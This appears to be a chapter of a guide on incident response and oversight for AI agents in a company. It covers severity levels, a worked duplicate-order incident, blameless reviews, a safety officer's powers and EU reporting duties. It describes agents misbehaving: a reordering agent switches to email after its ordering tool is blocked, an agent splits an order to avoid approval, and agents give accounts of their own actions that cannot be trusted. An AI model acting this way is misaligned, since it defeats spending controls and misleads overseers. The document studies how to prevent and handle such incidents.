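Software can also do some of the groundwork. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes a Google system that gathers recent changes and similar past incidents within about two minutes and attaches them to the alert, with links to the sources. The system has read-only access, so it cannot make the incident worse.

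### Who does what during an incident

Google's *Managing Incidents* tells the story of Mary, a fictional engineer who tries to fix a growing outage alone. She is too busy to tell anyone what she is doing. Managers keep asking her when the outage will end, and a colleague who wants to help changes the live system without telling her, which brings down the remaining servers.

Google separates the roles in incident response, following a system that firefighters established in 1968 for managing wildfires. The incident commander keeps track of the whole situation, assigns work and holds any role that nobody else has taken. Only the operations lead and their team may change the system. A communications lead keeps everyone else informed. A planning lead arranges handovers and lists temporary changes to reverse later. They all work from one shared document. At a handover, the outgoing commander explicitly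 tells the new one that they are now in charge and stays on the line until the new commander confirms it.

Google's chapter recommends declaring an incident if a second team has to help, if customers can see the problem, or if an hour's concentrated work has not solved it. Google's *Incident Response*, from a later book, describes a team that never declared one. In May 2017 a developer noticed that new software for the Google Home speaker was requesting voice-recognition files far too often, and stopped its release at 25% of users. The team blamed a known bug, raised the limit on requests and resumed the release. On a weekend in June, half of users' requests failed. The team relieved the symptoms three times before it identified the cause. Google concluded that the release should have waited until the team understood the problem. The distributor's restart rule guards against the same mistake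 by requiring the owner to name the cause first.

### A severity scale

Sidhu and colleagues found no standard way of classifying AI incidents by severity, so each company has to write its own scale. The distributor's might look like this:

| Level | Threshold | Example | Who is woken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Permanent harm to many people, or a likely loss above $250,000 | The customer-service agent sends 400 customers' bank details to strangers | Person on call, safety officer, head of IT security and a senior executive |
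| Serious | Harm to outsiders that takes more than a day to repair, or $25,000 to $250,000 at risk | The reordering agent sends duplicate orders to 21 suppliers | Person on call, safety officer and the agent's owner |
| Moderate | Harm that staff can repair within a day, or $5,000 to $25,000 at risk | An agent gives 60 customers the same credit twice | Person on call; the owner hears in the morning |
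| Minor (not an incident) | A breach or near miss with little or no harm | The reordering agent splits a glove order to avoid approval | Nobody; an analyst reads the alert in working hours |

The person on call should set an incident's severity level based on what may be happening, not only on what they can already prove, and can lower it later. The level determines how fast people respond, but even a minor breach can reveal a gap that needs urgent repair.

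Each level also needs a playbook, a short set of written instructions. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research to rank ways of improving AI security. Incident response playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but were not among the ten most important priorities. That seems fair, since a playbook costs little to write. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but a company can write a playbook without buying such services.

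### A night of duplicate orders

The distributor's reordering agent starts its run at 02:00 on a Wednesday. The online portal that passes its orders to suppliers is slow that night. The portal accepts each order but takes so long to confirm it that the agent's ordering tool returns "timed out". The agent treats the order as failed and places it again. The ordering system rejects any order that repeats an earlier reference number, but the agent creates a new order with a new number each time.

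By 02:31 the agent has sent 100 orders averaging $2,500. The warehouse needs 38 of them, and the other 62 are duplicates. Every order is below the $5,000 approval limit, but together they reach the nightly cap of $250,000. Software blocks the ordering tool and rings the engineer on call. The agent can still send email, so it starts emailing its orders to suppliers instead. At 02:41 the monitor raises a second alert.

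The engineer reads both alerts at 02:44. She does not know whether the fault is in the portal, the tool or the agent. She revokes the agent's credentials anyway at 02:49, because buyers can easily order by hand in the morning, while each extra order puts another $2,500 at risk. By then the agent has emailed nine more duplicates, for a total of 71. The first duplicate went out at 02:04, so the time to contain is 45 minutes.

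The $177,500 of unwanted orders makes this a serious incident. The engineer wakes the safety officer and the purchasing manager, who owns the agent. By 03:00 the officer is in command, the engineer is handling operations, and the manager is listing suppliers to call.

The engineer next preserves the evidence, before anyone repairs anything. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends freezing the task queues, copying the agent's memory and storing logs in a form that reveals tampering. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) also recommends saving the agent's permissions, its tool versions and any messages it exchanged with other agents. The engineer saves all of this, along with the agent's instructions and model version, and asks the portal's operator to keep its own logs.

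In the agent's memory she finds a note from 02:20: "Portal unreliable. Resend orders until confirmed." The agent would have read this note at the start of its next run and might have repeated the fault even if the portal was only a little slow. She copies the note as evidence, then deletes it from the live memory. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists deleting unsafe memories among the steps a company's playbook should cover.

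At 04:00 the officer looks for other agents with the same weakness, searching for those with the same tool or similar instructions. She does not pause all 100 agents that the register lists on the same model, because nothing yet suggests that the model alone is at fault and a pause would delay about 119 tasks an hour. Her search finds fourteen agents with a standard instruction to retry failed actions, three of which can spend money or give credits. She blocks those three from doing so and has an analyst search the past 30 days of traces for requests that an agent repeated after a timeout. The analyst finds that the customer-service agent gave four customers the same credit twice the week before, and that none of them had complained.

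When the suppliers open at 06:30, the buyers phone them, because another email would only add to the confusion. They cancel the duplicates one by one so that the 38 genuine orders still arrive. The engineer, who has been up since 02:31, hands over to a colleague at 08:00. By noon the buyers have reached all 21 suppliers. They have cancelled 58 duplicates at no charge and nine for a 10% fee, which costs $2,250 in total. The other four have already shipped, and the distributor keeps the $10,000 of goods to sell later.

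That afternoon, engineers replay the run in a test system. The agent places duplicate orders in none of 20 runs with the portal at normal speed, and in seven of 20 with the portal slowed down. The engineers change the tool so that it reports a slow order as "unconfirmed" and returns an instruction to check the order's status. The agent then completes 60 runs on the slow portal without a duplicate. The change has clearly helped, but by the rule of three the fault could still occur in up to 5% of such runs. The engineers therefore also make the tool give any repeat order for the same product, supplier and night the same reference number, so that the ordering system will reject the repeat whatever the model does.

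The agent restarts on Friday night with tighter limits. Its nightly cap falls to $120,000, it cannot send email, and its orders wait until 07:00 so that a buyer can cancel them before a supplier sees them. After two weeks without a duplicate order, the purchasing manager may ask to restore the old limits.

### What differs from a software outage

An agent given the same input may fail on some runs and not others, so its faults are usually harder to reproduce, and fixes harder to confirm, than those in ordinary software. In the distributor's test, 13 of the 20 runs on the slow portal went well. Iyer notes that exact reproduction requires an unchanging model and settings that remove the randomness from its output, and companies rarely run agents that way. Engineers therefore have to measure how often a fault occurs. They need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one run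 in 20. If the provider has since replaced the model, they may never see the fault again, which makes the saved trace even more valuable.

An incident can happen even when every part works as designed. An agent can order the same gloves twice, for example, if the portal accepts both orders, the tool correctly reports that the first request timed out, and the agent follows its instruction to try again. This can also happen without AI, and *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on preventing major outages in which no component fails. But agents make such failures harder to recognise. *AIR* (2026), a paper on incident response for agents, points out that whether an action is harmful often depends on intent and context. The log entry for a glove order doesn't show whether the warehouse needs the gloves.

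As in the Replit case, the agent's own account is not evidence of the cause. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want agents to log their reasoning, along with a separate record of what each agent did. Where the two differ, investigators should trust the record of actions. They can use the agent's explanation as a lead and test it as the distributor's engineers did, by changing the suspected cause and running the task again.

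Responsibility is also harder to assign. Iyer observes that a harmful action may involve the model, the author of the instructions, the owner of the tool and the manager who approved the agent. In the distributor's case, a clerk wrote "try again", an IT engineer built the tool, the safety officer approved the agent without a test for slow replies, and an outside company runs the portal. Each could reasonably blame another. The agent's owner should be responsible for ensuring that every repair is completed, and each repair should have a named person and a deadline. Because the safety officer approved the agent, someone else should lead the review. The company cannot pass responsibility to the agent itself. Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had invented a refund policy, was "a separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024.

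Harm from an agent can continue after the agent is stopped, whereas an outage usually ends when the service is working again. The distributor had stopped its agent by 02:49, but the suppliers still had 71 unwanted orders, and restoring the distributor's database would not have cancelled any of them. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's reporting template has a field for an incident's end date but does not define it, so one company might give the date of the repair and another the date the harm stopped. The distributor should record both dates.

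### Reviews without blame

After a significant incident, Google's engineers write a postmortem, a record of what happened, the harm, the causes and the planned changes. Google's *Postmortem Culture* recommends one after data loss, a slow recovery or a monitoring failure. Senior engineers then check whether the draft examines the causes in enough depth. O'Reilly's chapter describes reviews as especially valuable when an incident set off no alarm, because such an incident probably points to a gap in monitoring. The distributor should therefore review the four double credits as carefully as the night of duplicate orders.

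These reviews are blameless, meaning that reviewers assume everyone had good intentions and acted sensibly on the information they had. The reviews avoid blame because people who expect punishment hide problems. Google gives the example of an engineer whose software release took down a critical service for four minutes. He reversed it at once, later described the episode at a company-wide meeting, and received applause and two bonuses. Google credits its reviews with reducing outages but gives no figures.

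Reviewers also tend to find more useful causes in blameless reviews. If they concluded only that the clerk wrote a careless instruction, the distributor would correct one sentence. Finding that fourteen agents have the same instruction, and that no test covers slow replies, leads to repairs across the fleet.

Blameless review is harder to apply to neglect. Suppose that in June the officer had warned the purchasing manager about repeated orders and later reminded him twice, and the manager had marked the repair as finished when nobody had started it. He had the information and did not act on it, so the assumption behind a blameless review is false. If the review leaves this out, its account of the incident is wrong, and other owners may conclude that they can ignore the officer's warnings.

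People usually reply that even neglect has causes worth finding. In *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?*, the blogger Tom argues that people should discuss mistakes openly and look for the reasons behind them. A reader commented that malicious intent might be an exception, but that there are often systemic problems behind that too. The purchasing manager may have had no engineer to do the work, or an executive may have told him to put the new warehouse first. Punishing him would then leave the next manager in the same position.

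This is a good reason to investigate neglect without blame, but not a good reason to ignore it afterwards. Aviation's more careful version of the idea, known as just culture, protects honest mistakes but not recklessness. One of its tests is whether a competent colleague with the same information and workload might have done the same. Such a colleague might well have written the clerk's instruction, or missed a deadline with too few engineers, but few would have reported a repair as finished when it had not begun.

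The distributor can separate the review from the decision about discipline. The reviewers record that the officer gave three warnings and that someone falsely closed the item, and they examine what allowed this to happen. The manager's superior decides whether to discipline him, using evidence other than what people volunteered in the review. Some staff will still say less once they know that discipline is possible. The company can limit this by writing down in advance a few narrow exceptions to blame-free review, such as concealing a breach or knowingly switching off a control. Blame-free review suits the engineer who makes a wrong decision at 02:44 much better than a manager who had months to decide.

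### Learning from other companies' incidents

The distributor has about 24 incidents a year, so it could learn a lot from other companies' failures if the public records were better.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of how organisations respond to AI incidents. It covers 9,705 entries from three public incident databases, each represented by one news article. A language model extracted the responses reported in each article and sorted them into 32 types. It found no response in 2,803 entries, some of which did not describe an AI incident. Among the 6,893 entries it classified, about a third mentioned an investigation. Depending on the database, courts, police or regulators acted in 34% to 45% of entries, someone restricted or withdrew the system in 20% to 25%, and the organisation responsible denied or avoided the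 problem in 3% to 4%.

To check the sorting, two people labelled 300 entries without seeing the model's answers. Their two sets of labels overlapped by 66%, and overlapped with the model's by 76% and 81%, so the model was about as consistent as a person.

The study's bigger weakness is that it relies on newspapers, which report lawsuits more often than software repairs. The low share of restricted systems therefore does not prove that companies left faulty ones running. The denial figure is probably also too low, since a company that stays silent rarely makes the news. The study did not examine whether any response worked, which a safety officer would most want to know.

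Records of agent failures have a similar problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) analyses 336 public records and finds that much of the apparent pattern in agents' harm and autonomy comes from how the cases became public. A researcher who demonstrates a flaw publishes different facts from a company that has lost a database. The paper therefore warns against treating its counts as failure rates. Its comparison with InjecAgent, a set of simulated attacks on agents, is more useful to the distributor because it shows that tests built only around attackers miss failures in which nobody attacked, such as the duplicate orders. This finding is more credible because the authors' employer sells agent-security products and so has more to gain from emphasising attacks.

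AI developers do not offer much of an example either. Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety policies of 11 developers, and only about half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. Their paper proposes a reporting template with initial, follow-up and final versions, in which the reporter marks dates and amounts as known, estimated or unknown.

The distributor could use the same labels in its own records. On the first morning, it would mark the time of the first duplicate order as known and the cost of cancelling the orders as estimated. The analyst searched 30 days of traces, so the number of earlier double credits would stay unknown unless someone searched the older records.

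## Authority and escalation

Nobody objected when the engineer stopped the reordering agent on the night of the duplicate orders, because the cost of leaving it running was obvious. During working hours, an owner with a backlog may well object to having an agent stopped. The safety officer therefore needs some powers that do not require the owner's agreement, and the company should write them down before a dispute arises.

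Companies differ on who may halt AI work. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports a poll of 500 US business leaders at technology firms with at least 5,000 employees. Half said their AI governance or ethics leaders had full independent authority to halt high-priority or revenue-generating projects that failed safety and ethical guardrails. Another 42% said a halt needed the board or the chief executive. The margin of error is four percentage points. Large technology firms probably have more governance staff than most companies, so the share with independent authority may be lower at firms like the distributor. The poll also asked about projects, which can often wait a week for a decision, whereas an agent that is leaking data has to be stopped immediately.

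Other managers are responsible for AI systems but lack the power to control them. In a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives by IBM and Oxford Economics (IBM, 2026), two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Of all respondents, 70% said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track. Their organisations had an average of 54 agent incidents in the past year, and about nine of these (17%) took more than four hours to contain. IBM sells software for managing AI, and executives have their own reasons to stress what they cannot control. A company can check whether it has the same problem by listing the agents a manager answers for and counting how many that manager could switch off.

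### The powers the officer needs

The officer should be able to refuse a launch, because an agent is easiest to restrict before anyone depends on it. Three months after launch, the clerks who used to do the work may have moved to other jobs. Business units also have good reasons to hurry. In the EY poll, 85% of respondents said their organisation put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting, and they reported that 52% of department-level AI initiatives had no formal approval or oversight.

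The usual objection is that such an officer will refuse too often, since people will blame her for an agent that fails but not for delayed savings. The distributor can limit this by giving her ten working days to decide on a high-tier agent and two on a low-tier one. She gives written reasons for each refusal, and the distributor counts how many refusals a senior executive later reverses. If she misses the deadline, the executive decides, and the agent should not be approved automatically.

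The safety officer needs to be able to stop any agent without prior approval, including one that the chief executive sponsors. Suppose the customer-service agent starts sending people other customers' details, and the only person who can approve a stop is on a two-hour flight. The agent would email 60 more customers before the plane lands. Pausing it for those two hours would cost about $400 in staff time.

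Brandon Sneider, a consultant, proposes on stateofai.pages.dev that a named person should have standing authority to pause any AI system for up to 72 hours on suspicion of an incident, with automatic notice to the board. The time limit is a good idea because it keeps a precaution from becoming a permanent ban that nobody decided on. However, after 72 hours the agent should stay off until an executive decides whether to restart it. Telling the board about every pause would be excessive at the distributor, where many pauses will be false alarms. A quarterly list is enough for all but critical incidents.

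The officer needs access to every trace, including those of agents that the lawyers, the personnel department and the executives use. Otherwise the officer would see the least of the agents that handle the most sensitive data. Confidentiality is a fair objection, and EU data protection law deals with a similar one by giving data protection officers access to personal data and binding them to secrecy. The distributor could give the safety officer access on the same terms, and have a named lawyer screen traces from the legal department's agents first.

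The officer sets the conditions for a restart so that the owner cannot reverse a stop five minutes later. Other people should be able to check these conditions, which might be 60 clean test runs or two weeks under a lower spending cap. She can require that a fault no longer occurs, but she should leave the choice of repair to the owner and the engineers, because if she designs the repair herself, she will later have to judge her own work.

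If a safety officer can stop agents but cannot pay for repairs, stopped agents will soon accumulate and their owners will want them back unrepaired. The distributor's officer could spend up to $25,000 per incident without approval, which was also the threshold for a serious incident. At an assumed $150 an hour, that would pay for more than 160 hours of a contractor's time. The finance department reviewed the spending afterwards and charged it to the owner's department. If the money had come out of the officer's budget, owners would have had a reason to leave repairs to her.

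The distributor's safety officer needs direct access to the board mainly for problems in a senior manager's own project. A report that passes through several managers can lose its most unwelcome sentence, as the Financial Times reported happened to the paper for Amazon's outage meeting. The officer should meet the board's risk committee alone every quarter, even when nothing is wrong. If they met only in a crisis, asking for a meeting would amount to an accusation, and she would be tempted to put it off.

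### Decisions that stay with owners

The owner decides whether an agent is worth having, what it is for, how to repair it and who does its work while it is off. The owner also decides what to offer a customer after a mistake, within the company's legal duties.

Managers also decide whether to accept a risk, up to limits that follow the severity scale. At the distributor, an owner may accept a risk if the worst plausible loss is below $25,000, and a department head may accept one up to $250,000. Above that, or where many people could suffer permanent harm, the chief operating officer may accept the risk only with the risk committee's agreement. The safety officer never accepts a risk on the company's behalf, because nobody independent would be left to provide effective challenge.

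European case law on data protection officers supports separating the safety officer's role from decisions about an agent's purpose. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a data protection officer who also chaired his employer's works council. It ruled that a data protection officer may have a conflict of interests if another role involves deciding the objectives and methods of processing personal data. Similarly, a safety officer who chose an agent's purpose would find it hard to block its launch.

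### Offices with powers written into law

The distributor's safety officer has no statute behind her, but three older offices do.

| Office | Operative words | Can the holder stop work? | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation safety officer (US nuclear rules) | "Stop unsafe operations" | Yes | "Organizational freedom", with authority set out in writing |
| Data protection officer (EU's GDPR) | "does not receive any instructions regarding the exercise of those tasks" | No | No dismissal or penalty for doing the job |
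| Accountable executive (US aviation rules) | "final authority over operations" | Yes | None; the holder also runs the business |

US hospitals and clinics that treat patients with radioactive material need a radiation safety officer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program* requires managers to give the officer "sufficient authority, organizational freedom, time, resources, and management prerogative" to identify problems, start or recommend corrections, stop unsafe operations and verify that the corrections happen. The mention of time and resources is worth copying, because a company can easily give someone authority without the time to use it.

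Under the NRC's medical rules, a radiation safety officer accepts the job in writing and may delegate tasks but not the responsibility. A qualified substitute may fill in for up to 60 days a year, a period that the NRC's proposed revision, *Reducing Barriers to Medical Use Licensing*, would extend. In industrial radiography, which uses radiation to find flaws in metal, the officer may "assume control" and stop operations when necessary, according to FindLaw's *Radiation Safety Officer for industrial radiography*.

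The data protection officer has more independence but less power. Under Article 38 of the GDPR, officers report directly to the highest level of management, and the company may not dismiss or penalise them for performing their tasks. But those tasks are mainly to advise and monitor. If the chief executive rejects the officer's advice, the company can carry on until a regulator or court intervenes.

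The job protection also has limits, since an employer may still dismiss the officer for other reasons. Helbing explains in *CJEU, judgment of 22 June 2022, C-534/20, Leistritz* that EU countries may protect these officers further, as Germany does. But that protection may not force an employer to keep an officer who fails to do the job properly. The extra German protection does not cover outside contractors, who can rely only on their service contracts.

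In aviation, companies that must have a safety management system must also have an accountable executive. Under the federal rules, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Title 14*, this person has final authority over operations, controls the money and the staff, and keeps ultimate responsibility for safety. The executive appoints managers to look for hazards, check the controls and report back. The company must also specify which levels of management may accept a safety risk. These rules prevent the position that two-thirds of IBM's technology chiefs described, because the person who answers for safety must also control the means of achieving it. But they do not make the executive independent, since the executive must also run flights and keep costs down.

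The distributor can combine parts of all three offices by giving its safety officer the radiation officer's power to stop work and the data protection officer's freedom from instructions. The chief operating officer, who controls the budget and the engineers, serves as the accountable executive. The eCFR requires airlines to state the duties and authority of their required managers in the company manual. The distributor could do this on one page, signed by the chief executive and sent to every owner, so that everyone already knows who may stop an agent at 02:44.

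### Reporting line and protection from dismissal

Written authority does little good if the officer fears losing her job for using it. A radiation safety officer who halts treatment at a busy clinic costs the hospital money, and the hospital pays her salary. The distributor's officer would be in the same position if she stopped the customer-service agent during its busiest week.

The safety officer should report to the chief operating officer on daily matters and to the board's risk committee on the safety of the company's agents. The heads of sales and purchasing, whose departments own many of the agents, should have no say over her pay. Her contract can require the company to get the committee's approval before dismissing her, cutting her pay or moving her to another job, and require the committee to hear her before it decides.

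These protections should not shield poor work. An officer who takes six weeks over every review, or whose refusals the executive reverses nine times out of ten, may be the wrong person for the job. The committee can judge this from the record of decision times, reversals and audits. A contract still protects her less than a statute would, because a company determined to remove her can abolish the post or pay compensation. Requiring approval at least means the directors hear her side first.

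### The escalation ladder

Most disagreements should end with the owner and never reach an executive. The ladder is for the rest.

| Step | Trigger | Who must answer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A breach needs a repair, or the officer sets a condition | The owner | One working day for a high-tier agent, five for others |
| 2 | The owner refuses, misses the deadline or reports unfinished work as done | The owner's department head | Two working days |
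| 3 | The department head sides with the owner or misses the deadline, or a serious incident occurs | The chief operating officer | One working day; immediately during an incident |
| 4 | The chief operating officer overrules the officer on a high-tier agent or does not answer, a critical incident occurs, or someone presses the officer to change a report | The chair of the risk committee | The officer tells the chair within 24 hours; the committee decides within ten days |

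Deadlines are useful because a missed deadline sends the problem to someone more senior, while a reminder leaves it with the person who has already ignored it. In the earlier example of neglect, this escalation process would have brought the matter to the purchasing manager's department head in June, after the manager missed his first deadline.

During a dispute, the more cautious arrangement stays in place. A stopped agent remains stopped, and an owner who has asked for a new permission has to wait. If an agent is still running with an overdue repair, a person approves its riskier actions until the dispute ends. A dispute over a high-tier agent can take four working days to pass through the first three steps, and keeping the customer-service agent off for 96 hours would cost about $19,200 in staff time. The sales department has to find those staff, so its head has a good reason to answer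 early.

Suppose the sales director wants the customer-service agent to give credits of up to $500 without approval, instead of up to $50. In 300 test runs, the agent gave three credits that the customer did not deserve. If 500 customers a week ask for a credit above $50, that rate means five wrong credits a week, costing at most $2,500. But three errors in 300 runs are consistent with anything from one to 14 wrong credits a week, which could cost up to about $7,000. Having staff spend six minutes checking each of these requests would cost $2,000 a week.

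The officer refuses, and the sales director appeals. The chief operating officer approves the change until 31 January, on condition that staff check 100 of the credits each week. The decision is reasonable even though the officer disagrees, because the company is risking only its own money and can afford the loss. If the change could leak customers' bank details, the customers would bear the harm, and the chief operating officer should not be able to accept that risk without the committee.

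### When the officer is overruled

An executive who overrules the officer signs a short entry in the register, giving the risk, the reason, the conditions and an end date within 90 days. The officer adds her objection, which nobody else may edit. She does not have to sign the approval, so the record shows who made the decision.

She then carries out the decision. She checks that the conditions are in place and watches the agent more closely, perhaps by having all its alerts ring a phone for the first week. She should not revoke its credentials to win the argument, since owners would then treat every later stop as a tactic. She can reopen the question if she has new evidence, such as a failure of the kind she predicted. She also keeps her power to stop the agent if it starts doing harm.

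The committee should see every case in which an executive overruled the safety officer. Five such cases in a year could mean that she is too cautious or that the executive is careless, and the directors can find out which by checking what happened to the five agents afterwards.

An instruction to break the law is different, because no manager can accept that risk for the company. If someone tells the officer to hide a data leak from a regulator, she refuses and tells the company's chief lawyer and the committee chair the same day. If they do nothing, she may have to go to the regulator. She should get her own legal advice before doing so, because the company's lawyers act for the company and, although many countries protect employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, the details vary. Resigning is a last resort, since it removes the person who knows most about the problem.

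### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets detailed duties for deployers of high-risk AI systems. Most of these systems have uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants and judging whether individuals are creditworthy. The list does not include reordering stock or matching invoices. But if the distributor opened a warehouse in Germany and bought an agent to shortlist applicants for jobs there, it would have the duties set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

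| Duty | What the distributor would do |
|---|---|
| Assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them | Train two recruiters who can reject a shortlist and pause the agent |
| Follow the provider's instructions, and use relevant and representative data where the deployer controls it | Give the agent complete applications and the current job description |
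| Monitor the system, and if it may present a risk, suspend it and tell the provider and the authority without undue delay | Stop the agent if it seems to reject older applicants unfairly |
| Report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider, then to the importer or seller and the authorities | Keep their emergency contacts in the register |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Extend the 90-day limit on full traces for this agent |
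| Inform workers and their representatives before using the system at the workplace, and inform people that it helps make decisions about them | Tell the works council, and put a notice in each job advertisement |

If recruiters had to ask the chief executive before pausing the shortlisting agent, a regulator might reasonably conclude that they lacked the "authority" the Act requires. The 42% of firms in EY's poll whose governance leaders need such approval should check that the people overseeing an AI system have that authority before using it for anything on the list.

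These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. High-risk systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The distributor should not count on this exemption for long, because providers keep withdrawing old models, and switching to a new one could well be a significant change.

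Deployers that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes some relief for companies with fewer than 750 staff, but the distributor has 2,000.

A company that builds its own agent may have further duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, a company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name can be a provider under the Act. If the distributor's engineers built the shortlisting agent, the company would be both provider and deployer, and would also have to meet the heavier testing and documentation requirements.

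Other parts of the Act already apply. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, notes that since 2 August 2026 people must be told when they are interacting with an AI system. This affects the customer-service agent if it writes to customers in the EU. Companies must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although since the July amendment they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

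The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 places no duties on the distributor and covers only the companies that signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The distributor rents models from such companies, so it could ask to see the auditors' findings before it renews a contract.

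### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Data protection and financial rules already set deadlines that an agent's mistake can trigger. None of the rules below requires an attacker, so an email to the wrong customer can be enough to trigger a deadline.

| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, to the regulator; without undue delay to the people concerned if the risk to them is high |
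| EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, for financial firms | A major technology incident | Four hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware; fuller reports follow |
| US bank regulators' incident rule | A computer-security incident that seriously disrupts a bank, or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours after the bank determines that it has occurred |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline for reporting data breaches to 96 hours and limiting the requirement to high-risk breaches, so the officer should check the current text. The financial rules do not apply to the distributor directly, but a bank that buys from it may demand similar deadlines in a contract. American states have their own data breach laws, with varying deadlines.

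Such decisions may be fairly frequent. IBM found that 37% of severe agent incidents led to data exposure or security breaches. The average company in its survey had about nine severe incidents a year, so about three of them would have had these results.

Suppose the customer-service agent sends 400 customers' bank details to strangers, and staff confirm this at 09:00 on a Tuesday. If the GDPR applies, the report is due by 09:00 on Friday. The company's lawyers and its data protection officer, if it has one, decide whether to report. The safety officer gives them the facts by noon on Tuesday: what data the agent sent, to how many people, when it started and whether it has stopped. The GDPR allows a company to add information later, so she should not delay the first report until she knows the cause.

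### Suppliers and customers

Outside the high-risk uses in the AI Act, the contract usually determines when the distributor must tell a supplier about an incident. The officer should tell the supplier on the first day anyway, because the supplier may delete its logs within weeks. She sends the times, the model version and the relevant tool requests, with customers' details masked, and asks the supplier to keep its records and say whether its other customers have the same problem.

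Such notices can also protect other companies if the supplier passes on the warning. If Railway had warned all its customers after the similar deletion on 13 April, PocketOS might have looked for keys that could delete its data. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing information about incidents as the second most important way to improve AI security.

Suppliers should also give notice. Under the GDPR, a supplier that handles personal data for the distributor must report a breach to the distributor without undue delay. The distributor's contract can set a fixed limit, such as 24 hours.

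A company is generally responsible to customers for what its agent tells them. In the Air Canada case, the correct refund policy was on another page of the airline's website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A disclaimer under the customer-service agent's emails may therefore give the distributor little protection. The agent can also promise customers more than the cap on the credits it can issue, so a monitor should look for such promises, and the owner should decide quickly whether to honour them.

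Agents can also bind a company to contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, two companies' software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The distributor could have argued that its duplicate orders were an obvious mistake, but it might have lost. The suppliers that cancelled 58 of the orders without charge may not have been obliged to do so.

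## Who should hold the job, and what it costs

A company can create a new post for the safety officer or add the duties to an existing job. Either way, the officer needs the powers to refuse a launch and stop an agent, enough time to use them, and no stake in how many agents the company launches.

### The candidates

The head of information security, or CISO, is the easiest choice because security teams already issue credentials, keep logs and answer alarms at night. Deloitte argues that CISOs could bring clear decision rights, named owners and measurable controls to AI, even where the risks lie outside security. But security staff mostly look for attackers, and the distributor's duplicate orders did not come from an attack. Security teams also set up agents themselves. In ITPro's *Tenable co-CEO Stephen Vintz says enterprises need to get serious*, Vintz, whose company sells security software,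 describes an agent that a company's own security team had misconfigured. It let thousands of employees retrieve financial models and internal messages they were not meant to see.

A chief AI officer probably knows more about agents than any other executive. But Computer Weekly's *The unstoppable rise of the Chief AI Officer* links the spread of the post to companies that want to deploy agents, earn a return on them and meet their governance obligations. These aims will sometimes conflict, and the return is the easiest to measure. *Who Owns AI Risk*, from the advisory firm Cherry Bekaert, says a chief AI officer needs clear authority to say no, even if that reduces adoption. Few people will use that authority if their bonus depends on adoption. A chief information officer has a similar problem, because their engineers build many of the agents.

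The risk or compliance department is more independent, and its staff already rank risks, challenge business units and report to the board. *The Changing Role of Risk Practitioners in Owning and Explaining AI Risk*, published by ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors and risk managers, says they are moving from passive reviewers to active stewards and need advanced skills in AI risk. They would also have to work faster, because a department that meets business units once a quarter is not ready to revoke an agent's credential in the middle of the night.

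A company could also leave safety to the agents' owners, with a small central team to keep the register and run the monitor. Owners know best which orders are sensible and which credits are fair. This works until an owner's interests differ from the company's, as they did when the purchasing manager reported an unfinished repair as done. Owners also cannot easily see a fault that fourteen agents in different departments share.

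A separate officer can review all of the company's agents and has no adoption target. The drawbacks are the salary and the risk that a newcomer without allies will lose most arguments. The distributor has enough work for a full-time officer, so a separate post is its best choice. A company with fewer agents could give the job to its CISO or a risk manager, as long as somebody else checks any agents run by that person's own team. A chief AI officer is suitable only if another executive is responsible for adoption.

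### What companies do now

The best figures on who is accountable for AI governance come from a survey of 514 CISOs by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search, reported by Hinton (2026) in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*. At companies with revenue under $1 billion, it was most often the CISO (26%). Between $1 billion and $10 billion, it was most often the CIO (38%). Above $10 billion, a chief AI officer or head of AI (22%) came ahead of the CIO (18%), but only 73 CISOs came from companies that large, so the lead is about three respondents.

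Between 15% and 19% of the CISOs said no single executive was accountable. Among the largest companies, 65% had a head of AI security, but only 18% had made it a dedicated job, while 47% combined it with another leadership role. Both sponsors sell services to security leaders, and Artico gains when companies create executive posts, but these interests would not obviously lead CISOs to misreport who holds a job.

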